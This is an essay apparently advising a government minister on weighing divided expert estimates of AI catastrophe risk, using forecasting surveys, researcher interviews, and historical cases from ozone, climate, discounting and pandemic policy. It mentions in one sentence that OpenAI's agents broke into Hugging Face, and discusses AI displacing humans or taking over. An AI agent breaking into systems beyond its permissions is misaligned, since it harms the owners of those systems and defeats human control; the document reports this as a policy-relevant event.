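Different long-run expectations explain more of the gap. Both camps in the adversarial collaboration thought there was about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans at cognitive work in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic didn't expect this until 2450. Skeptics argued that the last few tasks would be hard to automate, as they have been for self-driving cars, that robots would lag behind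 software, and that people might choose not to use such systems widely.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10. The medians for the separate periods needn't add up to the median for the whole period.

| When a bad outcome from AI happens | Concerned median | Skeptical median |
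|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The concerned and skeptical camps come close to agreeing that AI might eventually do terrible harm, but disagree much more about when. Timing isn't the whole dispute, because the harms they nearly agree on include some that fall well short of extinction. The median estimate of the chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100 was 12 percent in the concerned camp and 0.02 percent in the skeptical camp.

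The minister should therefore ask a skeptical adviser whether "very unlikely" means "not this century" or "never". If it means "not this century", the government still has a risk to prepare for, though it may have more time. Several skeptics didn't find their own low estimates comforting. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity should get the same policy response as a 25 percent chance.

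### What counts as an extraordinary claim

The camps' timelines partly reflect more general beliefs about the world. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that long theoretical arguments seldom predict it well. The concerned camp thought more about the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both camps agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but skeptics applied this to the claim that AI would kill everyone, since humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned camp applied it to the claim that humans would survive alongside something smarter than themselves.

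One participant described the two habits of thought as "default-success" and "default-failure". Suppose someone knows so little that they give every step a 50 percent chance. If five things must all go wrong for humanity to die out, the risk is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 3 percent. If five things must all go right for it to survive, the risk is about 97 percent. Both calculations reflect the same uncertainty about each step and differ only in whether extinction or survival requires all five.

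Better evidence about a single step would change either result, but it wouldn't show which list of steps was right. So the minister shouldn't expect a few experiments to end the dispute, even if they are worth paying for. Rosenberg and colleagues don't know why people start with such different views, but they suggest that professional training, personality and social incentives may all contribute.

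### Laboratories and universities

Opinions about automating AI research also vary with where people work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were at universities. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The most common reasons were that it would make other AI dangers worse and that society wouldn't adapt in time.

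The researchers agreed less about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design ever better successors until the process no longer needs people. Only two clearly dismissed the possibility. Most of those at the companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvements. Academics were more likely to expect major obstacles and doubted that growth would be explosive. One doctoral student, for example, didn't think current language models could come up with groundbreaking ideas.

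Participants offered several explanations for this split. A former company researcher said that insiders had seen firsthand how fast AI was improving and how earlier objections turned out to be false. Company leaders also encourage staff to discuss these scenarios, whereas an academic who raises them risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and the companies also need to impress investors.

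These explanations should lead the minister to different conclusions. If insiders have better evidence, she should get them to share it. If the companies mainly attract believers and reward optimism, she should discount what their staff say. The interviews can't separate these causes, because the interviewees were explaining their own side's opinions and their rivals'. The sample was also small, and ten of the 25 interviewees were recruited through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations.

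She could learn more by giving independent academics access to unreleased systems. If they came to share the insiders' views, it would probably be partly because they had better evidence. Without such access, the two groups' evidence may come to differ even more. Of the 20 participants with a clear view, half expected companies to keep AI systems capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected companies to release them publicly.

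In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer traces academic caution to the "AI winters", when researchers had a bad reputation for having promised too much. He recalls that academics came to prefer rigorous results to predictions, while futurists reasoned from very abstract frameworks. Academics, futurists and people from industry were still easy to tell apart at a 2017 event in Asilomar, but they no longer are, because AI can already do so much that talking about its dangers takes less speculation.

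AI researchers used to find that their methods worked less well in the real world than they had hoped. More recently, some methods have worked much better than expected. Academics' caution and AI companies' confidence are both reasonable lessons from experience, but from different periods.

People with similar attitudes can picture different futures. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, to list the conditions under which it would make sense to let AI improve itself. Everyone in the group was skeptical about going ahead, but their conditions ranged from fixing weaknesses in cybersecurity to making sure AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes.

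Conitzer thinks the experts had different outcomes in mind. Some imagined a much better version of today's AI, still mostly confined to computers. Others imagined AI that runs factories and robots, or AI whose thinking people couldn't follow. Two advisers who picture different outcomes may give the minister different probabilities without either having misjudged the evidence, so she should ask each what they expect to happen before comparing their numbers.

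### Whether the field is immature

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI research to alchemy and treat lasting disagreement among experts as a sign of an immature field. If immaturity were the main cause, experts should disagree mostly about how AI systems work, and they should disagree less as they understand those systems better.

The adversarial collaboration suggests that the field's immaturity explains much of the concerned camp's alarm but not why the skeptics don't share it. The median concerned participant's risk estimate would fall from 25 percent to 2 percent if most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed that someone had solved it in principle. Concerned participants worry mainly that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe. The same news wouldn't change the median skeptic's estimate. Skeptics doubt that society changes quickly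 or that anything could easily kill everyone, and a complete theory of how AI systems work wouldn't settle either point.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) attributes the lack of stable scientific consensus to rapid technological change. The two explanations are compatible, since a field may stay immature because its subject keeps changing. But while more research should bring experts closer if they merely know too little, if AI is changing too fast, they may agree about one generation of systems only after companies have replaced it. Agreement would then be of little use unless research sped up or development slowed down.

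The field's immaturity matters most for what the minister can require of a company. In a mature field, engineers know which tests a machine must pass and why passing them makes it safe. AI researchers know much less about what their tests leave out, so a license based on those tests would protect people less than it appears to.

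## How climate policy handled split expert opinion

Governments have acted on immature science before. In 1987 they agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, because some scientists thought CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1992 they signed a convention on climate change, although scientists couldn't yet show that people had warmed the planet.

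### Treaties made before the evidence was in

By 1974 chemists had theorized that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them down and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, told the Senate that scientists had established little else when countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005) recalls that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. Computer models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emissions, and their predictions changed with every refinement. British scientists had reported a seasonal "hole" in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985, but most scientists considered it an anomaly that might have natural causes.

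The evidence came soon afterward, in March 1988, when an international panel reported that ozone had thinned over North America, Europe and much of Asia between 1969 and 1986, and that CFCs were to blame. The treaty had set up expert panels to review the science regularly, so governments could tighten it without starting again. Governments eventually extended it from 8 chemicals to more than 90 and replaced limits with phase-outs.

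Benedick has some reason to stress how bold his own treaty was. He also says it required a shared body of data, which about 150 scientists from several countries had spent more than a year compiling. The negotiators acted before anyone had proved the harm, but they didn't have to choose between experts whose estimates differed a hundredfold.

The models underestimated ozone loss. Chlorine over Antarctica had risen from 0.6 to 2 parts per billion with no visible effect on ozone, which then collapsed. The British team hesitated to publish its measurements because they seemed too implausible. American and Japanese satellites had missed the collapse because their software discarded readings so far below what the models predicted.

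The climate convention had a weaker result. In 1990, the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, predicted faster warming in the next century than in the past 10,000 years. According to *The limits of consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007), that conclusion helped start the negotiations. But the IPCC also said that the warming so far could be natural variation, and that scientists would probably need a decade or more to detect the human contribution unequivocally.

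Article 3.3 of the convention addresses this gap with the mild Rio version of the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The convention set no binding limits on emissions, and the world's carbon dioxide emissions have since risen by more than half. Giving up fossil fuels is far harder than replacing CFCs, so the wording can't be the only reason for the rise. Still, a minister who wants her AI law to change anything should notice that the Montreal Protocol set amounts and dates for named chemicals, while Article 3.3 only ruled out uncertainty as a reason for delay.

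### Confidence and likelihood

The IPCC has to report what scientists think even when they disagree. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) separates the likelihood of an outcome from confidence in the finding. Likelihood terms stand for probabilities. "Likely" means at least 66 percent, "very likely" at least 90, "unlikely" at most 33 and "very unlikely" at most 10. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, lead authors should say so and give no probability. They may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

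Climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, shows why both scales are useful. In 2013 the IPCC said it was likely to be between 1.5 and 4.5°C, the same range it had given in 1990. By then far more research supported the range, but only the confidence scale could show that.

The IPCC called a climate sensitivity above 6°C very unlikely, with medium confidence. But it had high confidence that sensitivity was likely between 1.5 and 4.5°C, which leaves a probability of at most 33 percent for values outside that range. It could therefore have said with high confidence that a value above 6°C was unlikely. The two statements are compatible, because people can be more confident of a vague claim than of a precise one.

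The minister could ask her advisers for both kinds of answer. The skeptic who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 percent and the concerned adviser who puts it at 25 percent would both call it "unlikely", perhaps with high confidence. They would really agree, but that wouldn't help her decide on a precaution that is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds 2 percent. She would still need to know each adviser's estimate and how confident each is that the risk is above or below 2 percent.

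Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so they suggest that authors write down their own assessments before any discussion. They also ask for information about unlikely but very harmful outcomes, since these can matter most to a decision. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of later IPCC reports, notes complaints that authors applied the guidance's scales inconsistently in 2013 and that the distinctions between the scales remain unclear.

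### Sea level and the missing ice

The West Antarctic Ice Sheet has been the hardest test of these rules. Much of it rests on rock below sea level, and floating ice shelves hold it in place. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that warming could destroy the shelves and bring disaster, but nobody could say how likely this was.

Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, trace what the IPCC did with the problem.

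| IPCC report | Rapid ice loss this century | How it affected the projections |
|---|---|---|
| 1990, 1995, 2001 | Unlikely, of low likelihood, then very unlikely | Left out |
| 2007 | Impossible to assess | Left out of the published range, 18 to 59 cm |
| 2013 | Could add up to several tenths of a meter (medium confidence) | Described in a caveat beside the range |
| 2021 | Deeply uncertain, with a "low-likelihood, high-impact" case | Could help add more than a meter under high emissions |

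By 2007, observers had seen changes in the ice that existing models couldn't explain, so the IPCC withdrew its earlier reassurance. It calculated that faster ice flow might add as much as 17 cm to sea level rise under the highest emissions, but left this out of its projected totals. The IPCC noted in a column heading that the range excluded rapid changes in ice flow, and in the text that larger values were possible. Some scientists thought it courageous to give no likelihood when the science couldn't support one. Others expected readers to take the range as complete.

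Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that the IPCC, by emphasizing what most scientists could agree on, had focused policymakers on the expected outcome, when policymakers also needed to understand the more extreme possibilities. A letter to Science, summarized in India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), called it misleading to suggest that the IPCC had understated the risk because it rushed to consensus.

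The letter's argument has merit, because the IPCC had openly said what it left out. But people who reuse the figures can easily miss the caveats. Kopp and colleagues examined five regional studies that relied on the IPCC's 2013 figures without help from an IPCC author. Four of the five treated the "likely" range as having a 90 percent chance of being right, when the IPCC meant about 66 percent. Four considered extra ice loss from Antarctica, but only one cited the IPCC's caveat as the reason.

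The climate scientist James Hansen (2007) thought the pressure began before anyone wrote a report. He suspected a "John Mercer effect", in which scientists who called Mercer alarmist seemed to gain authority, and those who played down the dangers seemed to get funding more easily. This is one man's impression, but the discarded ozone readings show that people can dismiss an extreme result without anyone wanting to suppress it.

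To estimate the risk that the models left out, Jonathan Bamber, Willy Aspinall and colleagues used structured expert elicitation, a formal procedure for questioning experts, recording their uncertainty and combining their answers. In their version, experts also answer test questions to which the organizers know the answers, and those who do well get more weight. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, concluded that planners should consider a sea-level rise of more than 2 meters this century. They estimated a 5 percent chance that the ice sheets alone would add more than 7.5 meters by 2200 if the world warmed by 5°C. Allowing for the possibility that several things go wrong together raised the estimates by roughly 15 percent.

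In 2021 the IPCC used these results without treating them as settled. It first combined projections from ice-sheet models in which it had medium confidence, then added, at low confidence, the elicitation and a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse. It kept the whole spread. For example, if one study's central range, from the 17th to the 83rd percentile, is 0.4 to 0.8 meters and another's is 0.6 to 1.6, the combined range is 0.4 to 1.6. Under either study, the true value has at least a 66 percent chance of falling inside that range. The combined range widens as the studies disagree more.

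The main projections of sea level rise by 2100 ranged from 0.28 to 1.01 meters, depending on emissions and how the ice responds, according to the Antarctic Environments Portal. The extreme case could add more than a meter. The IPCC called this case "low-likelihood", but the Met Office's *Past and future sea level rise* states that scientists can't currently say how likely it is. The label is therefore a judgment, though readers could easily mistake it for a measurement.

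Sea level has so far followed the more cautious projections. *Evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6* finds that the IPCC's 2013 projections closely match observations since 2007. This is good evidence that the IPCC understands the ordinary causes of sea-level rise, but little evidence about whether the ice could collapse later. Some high estimates have also come down. Van de Wal (2022) put the high end at 1.6 meters by 2100 under very high emissions, and the US government cut its most extreme scenario from 2.5 meters to 2 meters. Because extreme figures had been published, scientists could check them and, in these cases, lower them.

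Planners have used the whole range of sea-level projections. In 2018 California told them to use the 83rd percentile for projects where they could tolerate some risk, and the most extreme scenario where they could tolerate almost none. Plans for a beach path and a power station on the same shore can therefore assume different sea levels. The minister could likewise use the skeptic's estimate for AI systems that a company can easily withdraw, and the concerned adviser's for systems that might be impossible to recall.

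### When the spread alone changes the answer

Economists advising on climate policy disagree about the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which to reduce future costs and benefits when comparing them with present ones. A benefit 100 years away is worth about fifty times as much today at a discount rate of 1 percent as at 5 percent.

For *Gamma Discounting* (2001), Martin Weitzman asked 2,160 economists which single discount rate they would use for climate projects. Their answers averaged about 4 percent, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Weitzman showed that a government giving weight to all their answers should use a rate that falls over time, even though each economist had recommended a constant one.

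*Positively gamma discounting* (Freeman and Groom, 2014) gives an example in which one economist recommends a discount rate of 1 percent and another recommends 7 percent. Preventing $1 million of damage a century from now is worth about $368,000 today at 1 percent and about $900 at 7 percent. The average of these values is about $184,000, which is equivalent to using a single rate of 1.7 percent. Averaging the two rates instead gives 4 percent, at which the benefit is worth about $18,000. Over long periods, the value at the high rate falls to almost nothing, so the average value depends almost entirely on the low rate.

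The textbook chapter *The Rate of Discount for Public Investments* derives Weitzman's formula for the rate at year *t*. If *m* is the mean of the answers and *s* their standard deviation,

*R*(*t*) = *m* / (1 + *t* × *s*²/*m*).

With *m* = 0.04 and *s* = 0.03, the rate after 100 years is 0.04 / (1 + 100 × 0.0009/0.04) = 0.04/3.25, or about 1.2 percent. This rate discounts a benefit from year 100 to year 99. Averaged over the century, the rate is about 2.1 percent, so the $1 million is worth $123,000 today. If all the economists had said 4 percent, it would be worth $18,000.

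When the minister averaged her advisers' probabilities, the spread between them didn't affect a decision she had to make at once, because expected losses rise in proportion to the probability of catastrophe. Disagreement about discount rates does matter, because present values don't fall in proportion to the rate. The spread would matter for AI too if her advisers gave her yearly risks. Suppose one says that AI has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the other says practically none. Applying the average of 1 percent a year gives a 63 percent risk over a century. But if one adviser is right and she can't tell which, the risk is half of 87 percent, or about 43 percent.

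The main objection is that Weitzman never established why the economists disagreed. If their answers express ethical views about how much to care for future generations, asking more economists won't resolve the differences, and Freeman and Groom accept that his method can be defended in that case. But if the economists were forecasting future interest rates, their answers are all estimates of the same number, and combining many estimates should be much more accurate than relying on one. With 2,160 independent forecasts, the rate would stay at almost exactly 4 percent. Even if the economists had copied one another so much that their answers counted as only 12 independent forecasts, the rate for benefits 400 years away would fall to 72 percent of its starting value, compared with 32 percent under Weitzman's method. His method triples the estimated damage from a ton of carbon.

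Weitzman thought most of the disagreement over discount rates was ethical. He and twelve other economists later held, in *Should Governments Use a Declining Discount Rate in Project Analysis?* (Arrow, Cropper and colleagues, 2014), that differences of opinion or values require a different approach from uncertainty about the economy. They still found the case for declining rates compelling, mainly because nobody knows how fast economies will grow. Britain and France already used such rates.

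Estimates of AI risk are forecasts, but averaging more of them wouldn't necessarily improve accuracy, because experts in the same camp share many background assumptions. Before pooling the estimates, the minister should also ask whether some of them depend on her advisers' values. For example, an adviser might not count a world run by AI as a catastrophe if the people in it are happy.

### Doubt for sale

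Some disagreement exists because someone paid for it. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how a few prominent American physicists, most of them known for Cold War research, cast doubt on the harms of tobacco smoke, acid rain, CFCs and greenhouse gases. They were seldom specialists in these subjects. A tobacco executive had put the strategy in writing in 1969: "Doubt is our product." It didn't require winning the argument, because governments would hesitate as long as the public thought scientists were still divided.

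CFC producers also had influence. Benedick says the European Community based its position largely on the data and claims of a few companies, whose executives often sat on official delegations. His team found an official European instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. In the United States, a DuPont spokesman said in 1986 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation" (quoted in *This Day in History*).

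DuPont had a financial interest in saying this, but it was a defensible opinion given what scientists could prove in 1986. Days after the findings of March 1988, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. A company's interest in a claim is therefore a reason to check the claim, but a better sign of manufactured doubt is that people keep expressing it whatever the evidence shows.

Another sign is that the dispute looks much bigger in public than in the research. In 2004 Oreskes examined 928 abstracts of scientific papers on climate change and found none that rejected the consensus on human-caused warming, though newspapers were still presenting the question as open. The ice-sheet dispute, by contrast, took place in scientific journals, between people who agreed that greenhouse gases warm the planet and who changed their opinions as measurements came in.

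By this test, the dispute about AI catastrophe is mostly real. Researchers disagree even in surveys, where they have no audience to impress, and members of both camps argued for eight weeks in the adversarial collaboration without coming much closer to agreement. Some people may still be paid to make particular claims. The test can also undervalue early warnings. In 1978, a search of the scientific literature would have found little support for Mercer's warning.

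### What AI lacks

Climate scientists can identify which part of sea-level rise they disagree about. Kopp and colleagues attribute about 38 percent of the rise from 1900 to 2018 to the expansion of warming water, 41 percent to glaciers and 29 percent to the polar ice sheets, with changes in water stored on land offsetting 8 percent. Experts agree on most of this account and disagree mainly about the future of the ice. Physics limits how much each part can contribute, and geological evidence shows how ice sheets behaved in warmer periods. Nobody can break down the risk of AI catastrophe like this, because the camps don't agree on whether to list the steps to extinction or the steps to survival.

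Elicitation would also be less reliable for AI. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* points out that it works best when organizers can check the experts against known data, which is difficult for events that nobody has observed. Organizers could test AI experts on next year's benchmark scores, but those who did well might still be poor judges of extinction risk. Authors following the IPCC's rules would probably have to report limited evidence and low agreement on the risk of AI catastrophe, and give no probability. They could give likelihoods for narrower questions, such as whether AI systems will soon be able to copy themselves to other computers, and describe the extreme outcomes in words.

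The Montreal Protocol began with moderate limits and allowed for revising them as evidence came in. This method doesn't require a complete theory or a long record, but it does require reviews frequent enough to keep up with the danger. The treaty requires a review at least every four years, which suited gases that build up in the air over decades. If an AI law with the same schedule had taken effect when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, its first review would not have been due until November 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

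## How pandemic policy handled split expert opinion

The negotiators on ozone and climate had years to collect evidence, but health officials who face a new virus may have only weeks. In 1976 the American government acted quickly against a pandemic that never came. The British government was slow to respond to the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020.

### One recommendation for President Ford

In January 1976, recruits at the Fort Dix army camp in New Jersey caught flu, and one of them died. He and several others had a swine flu virus related to the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus, so it could clearly pass between people. But only 13 were known to have fallen ill, and investigators found no spread outside the camp. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs the government's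 response.

On March 10 a committee of outside experts met at the Center for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2 and 20 percent, but the flu specialist Edwin Kilbourne thought one was very likely. Nobody argued for a specific estimate at the meeting, so the members didn't have to explain why some of their estimates were ten times higher than others. They agreed that a pandemic was possible and that manufacturers should make a vaccine.

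Russell Alexander, a public health expert from the University of Washington, asked what evidence would make the government store the vaccine instead of injecting it. He thought doctors should be conservative about putting foreign material into 200 million people. Nobody answered him. David Sencer, the CDC's director, was chairing the meeting, and he and his staff had already rejected stockpiling. The vaccine took two weeks to work, whereas flu develops within days and spreads through air travel. A colleague had also warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator.

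Sencer then wrote a memo with four options, and Neustadt and Fineberg think he framed three of them to be rejected. The fourth was to vaccinate 213 million people in three months for $134 million. Manufacturers grow flu vaccine in eggs and had to order the eggs within two weeks, so Sencer called the decision "go or no go". The deadline applied only to making the vaccine, but he tied the decision to inject people to it as well.

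The experts' doubts dropped out of the advice as it passed to more senior officials. Sencer described their private odds as a "strong possibility". David Mathews, the health secretary, asked for the probability and was told it was "unknown". He then wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

President Ford looked for dissent. On March 24 he asked a room of scientists for a show of hands, and every hand went up. He then waited in the Oval Office in case anyone wanted to share doubts in private, but nobody came. His aides hadn't invited Alexander, and one scientist who was there later regretted keeping quiet. Ford announced the program that afternoon.

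Vaccination began on October 1 and had reached more than 40 million people by December 16, when officials suspended it. Vaccinated people seemed to be about eleven times as likely as others to develop Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal. Officials put the risk of the syndrome at about 1 in 105,000 and the risk of death at 1 in 2 million, which implies roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths among 40 million people. Later studies found a much smaller risk or no proven link, according to *Vaccine Hesitancy*. That fall, doctors found only one case of swine flu that they couldn't trace directly to pigs.

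### A bad decision or bad luck

Most of the experts had put the chance of no pandemic at 80 to 98 percent, so it was not bad luck that none came, and Sencer should have planned for that outcome above all. The paralysis could more plausibly be called bad luck, although a Minnesota official who searched the medical literature that November found earlier reports of paralysis after flu shots.

Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, defend the decision they helped to make. They argue that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, and that if swine flu had spread, the vaccine's benefits would have far outweighed its risks. A rough calculation supports vaccinating over doing nothing. If a pandemic would have killed 50,000 Americans and vaccinating everyone beforehand would have saved half of them, then even with a 2 percent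 chance of a pandemic, the program would have saved 0.02 × 25,000 = 500 lives on average. At the vaccine's estimated risk, vaccinating 200 million people would have killed about 100.

But the government could also have made the vaccine and waited for a second outbreak before using it. Waiting would probably have avoided the 100 deaths, but vaccination would have started late if a pandemic came. If the chance of a pandemic was 2 percent, vaccinating at once was better only if a late start would have led to the loss of more than about a fifth of the 25,000 lives. If the chance was 20 percent, losing more than about 2 percent of those lives would have been enough. The experts' unstated probabilities therefore differed enough to change the answer to Alexander's question.

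The harm a late start would have done is hard to judge. Some skeptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak. The program vaccinated 6.4 million people in its best week, and at that rate vaccinating 213 million would have taken 33 weeks. People would surely have hurried more if a deadly virus had been spreading. Still, the 33-week figure is as much evidence against Sencer's three-month plan as against stockpiling.

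In *Reflections*, the concluding chapter of their book, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that officials should have decided separately whether to make the vaccine and whether to inject it. They suggest an automatic trigger for the injections, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Congress's auditors wanted set points for reconsidering the program, and Sencer replied that officials had reconsidered it three times. But nobody had written down the program's assumptions in March, so the reviewers had none to check. As long as advisers told Ford that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown, months without a case gave him no reason to stop the program.

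Sencer and Millar themselves concede that the decision to start vaccinating because of the Fort Dix outbreak is open to serious question, and that making the program a presidential initiative made it harder to stop. Ordering the vaccine was a sensible bet, but committing in March to vaccinate everyone was a bad decision, even though it would have looked brilliant if a pandemic had followed.

### Masks, aerosols and the burden of proof

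In 2020 experts disagreed about whether masks worked and how the coronavirus traveled, and officials had to advise the public before anyone had run the relevant trials. On February 29 the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans to stop buying masks, saying that they didn't protect the general public and that health workers needed them. On April 3 the CDC recommended cloth masks because people without symptoms were spreading the virus. Three days later the World Health Organization (WHO) still said there was no evidence that masks protected healthy people in the community. On June 5 it began recommending masks where the virus was widespread and people couldn't keep apart, while admitting that it still had no direct evidence for masking everyone.

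Observational studies had accumulated since April, but the WHO was also asking for less proof than it had then. The British doctor Trisha Greenhalgh and several colleagues had urged a lower standard of proof that spring as a precaution, since masks were cheap and the disease was deadly. Their opponents worried that hospitals would run short of masks and that wearing them would make people careless about keeping their distance.

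A Danish trial published that November shows how much depended on the standard of proof. About 6,000 people took part, and researchers advised half of them to wear surgical masks outside the home. Over the next month 1.8 percent of the mask group and 2.1 percent of the others caught the virus. Allowing for chance, the result was compatible with anything from a 46 percent reduction in infections to a 23 percent increase. An official who won't recommend masks until a trial proves that they work would conclude from this that she shouldn't. An official who will recommend them unless a trial rules out a worthwhile benefit would conclude that she should. (The trial didn't test whether masks protect other people.)

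A much larger trial in Bangladesh later found that promoting masks cut confirmed symptomatic infections by about a tenth. But in 2023 a review led by Tom Jefferson for Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical research, concluded that community masking probably makes little or no difference. Cochrane's editor-in-chief then warned that the review did not prove masks don't work, because the evidence was inconclusive. Three years of research had narrowed the dispute, but policymakers still had to choose a standard of proof.

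The argument over airborne spread had larger practical consequences. If the virus traveled mainly in large droplets that soon fall to the ground, people should keep their distance and wash their hands. If it floated in fine particles called aerosols, they also needed fresh air and better masks. On March 28, 2020, the WHO announced as a "fact" that Covid-19 was not airborne. Yet on March 10, one sick singer had attended a choir practice in Washington State, and 52 of the other 60 people there became confirmed or probable cases. In July, Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an appeal, supported by 239 scientists, asking health authorities to recognize airborne transmission. The WHO replied within days that it couldn't rule out such transmission in crowded, badly ventilated rooms but needed more research. It clearly acknowledged airborne transmission in the spring of 2021.

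Heneghan, Jefferson and others argued in 2021 that researchers couldn't draw firm conclusions about airborne spread because they had so rarely grown live virus from air samples. Greenhalgh and her coauthors answered that nobody had ever grown measles or tuberculosis from room air, though both are airborne, and that direct evidence for spread by large droplets was thin. Their argument was better. The WHO had demanded strong proof of airborne spread while assuming droplet spread, although little would have been lost by ventilating rooms if the aerosol scientists had been wrong.

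### Two declarations

By the autumn of 2020, experts were disputing whole strategies. On October 4, Martin Kulldorff of Harvard, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford published the Great Barrington Declaration, which proposed "focused protection". Governments would shield the people most at risk and let everyone else live normally and build up immunity through infection. Ten days later, 80 researchers replied in The Lancet with the John Snow Memorandum, which called for suppressing the virus until vaccines arrived.

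| Question | Great Barrington Declaration | John Snow Memorandum | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a country shield the vulnerable while the virus spreads among everyone else? | Yes, for example by testing nursing home staff and delivering groceries to the old | No, because they may be 30 percent of the population in some places | Factual |
| Will infection produce lasting immunity in the population? | Yes | There is no evidence that it will | Factual |
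| Is it worth keeping restrictions until there is a vaccine? | No, the damage would be irreparable and worst for the poor | Yes, vaccines could arrive within months | Both |
| Who should bear the burden? | Mainly those at high risk, with help | Everyone, until infections are low | Mostly values |

Events soon settled part of the disagreement. On November 9, five weeks after the declaration, Pfizer and BioNTech announced that their vaccine worked, and Britain began vaccinating in December. If restrictions had ended, anyone infected in October as a result would have missed a vaccine by a few months. Both sides were partly right about immunity, since infection gave considerable protection against severe illness but many people still caught the virus again.

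People who agreed on all these facts could still have disagreed about how many months of lost schooling are worth one old person's life, or whether a government may confine people at low risk to protect others. The John Snow Memorandum acknowledged that lockdowns had damaged health and the economy, so both sides agreed that restrictions did harm.

Supporters of each document cited its signatures. The Great Barrington list grew to hundreds of thousands, most of them members of the public, and the John Snow list to about 7,000 researchers and health workers. Anyone could sign the Great Barrington Declaration online, and journalists found invented names on it, including a "Dr. Johnny Bananas". The lists showed that some well-qualified scientists rejected lockdowns and others strongly supported suppression, but not what share of experts held either view, because nobody had surveyed a representative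 sample. Signers also had no way to accept a document's factual claims while rejecting its values.

### What the British inquiry found

In Britain, scientists advised the government through the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the second report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, examines how SAGE handled disagreement. SAGE gave ministers minutes that presented one central view, as a review of the 2009 flu pandemic had recommended. The minutes left out minority opinions and only occasionally recorded how confident the scientists were. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who advised the government, complained that this approach gave ministers too few options and pushed their decisions in one direction.

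Hallett nevertheless judges that, on balance, the consensus method worked. One adviser estimated that it caused a delay of two days at most. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, argued that a prime minister given several opinions would ask which one to listen to, and would then act on one person's view. That is a real danger, since laypeople have few good tests for choosing between experts. But consensus without a record of dissent has the same weakness as Ford's show of hands, because ministers can't tell whether everyone was sure or the doubters kept quiet. Hallett recommends that the minutes state how confident the group is, explain what it is uncertain about and offer a range of options.

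The omission of policy options may have mattered more than that of expert opinions. John Edmunds, one of the modelers, told the inquiry that the modelers were slow to study lockdowns in early March 2020 because they didn't know whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. In 1976, Sencer left stockpiling out of his memo because he thought it was unworkable. In both cases, advisers largely set aside an important option before the head of government could consider it.

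SAGE also drew on a narrow group. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, admitted a tendency to appoint scientists who were already known, and another participant complained that people from two London universities dominated the modeling. Hallett recommends a register of experts, open to applications, to guard against groupthink. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, did seek out dissenters, holding a "challenge" meeting on September 20, 2020, with several of them, including Heneghan. Markson reports in *Covid Inquiry* that Nicola Sturgeon, who led the Scottish government, asked her advisers to tell her when they disagreed and about what. Sturgeon's practice was probably more useful, because it brought out disagreement among people who were already following the evidence daily.

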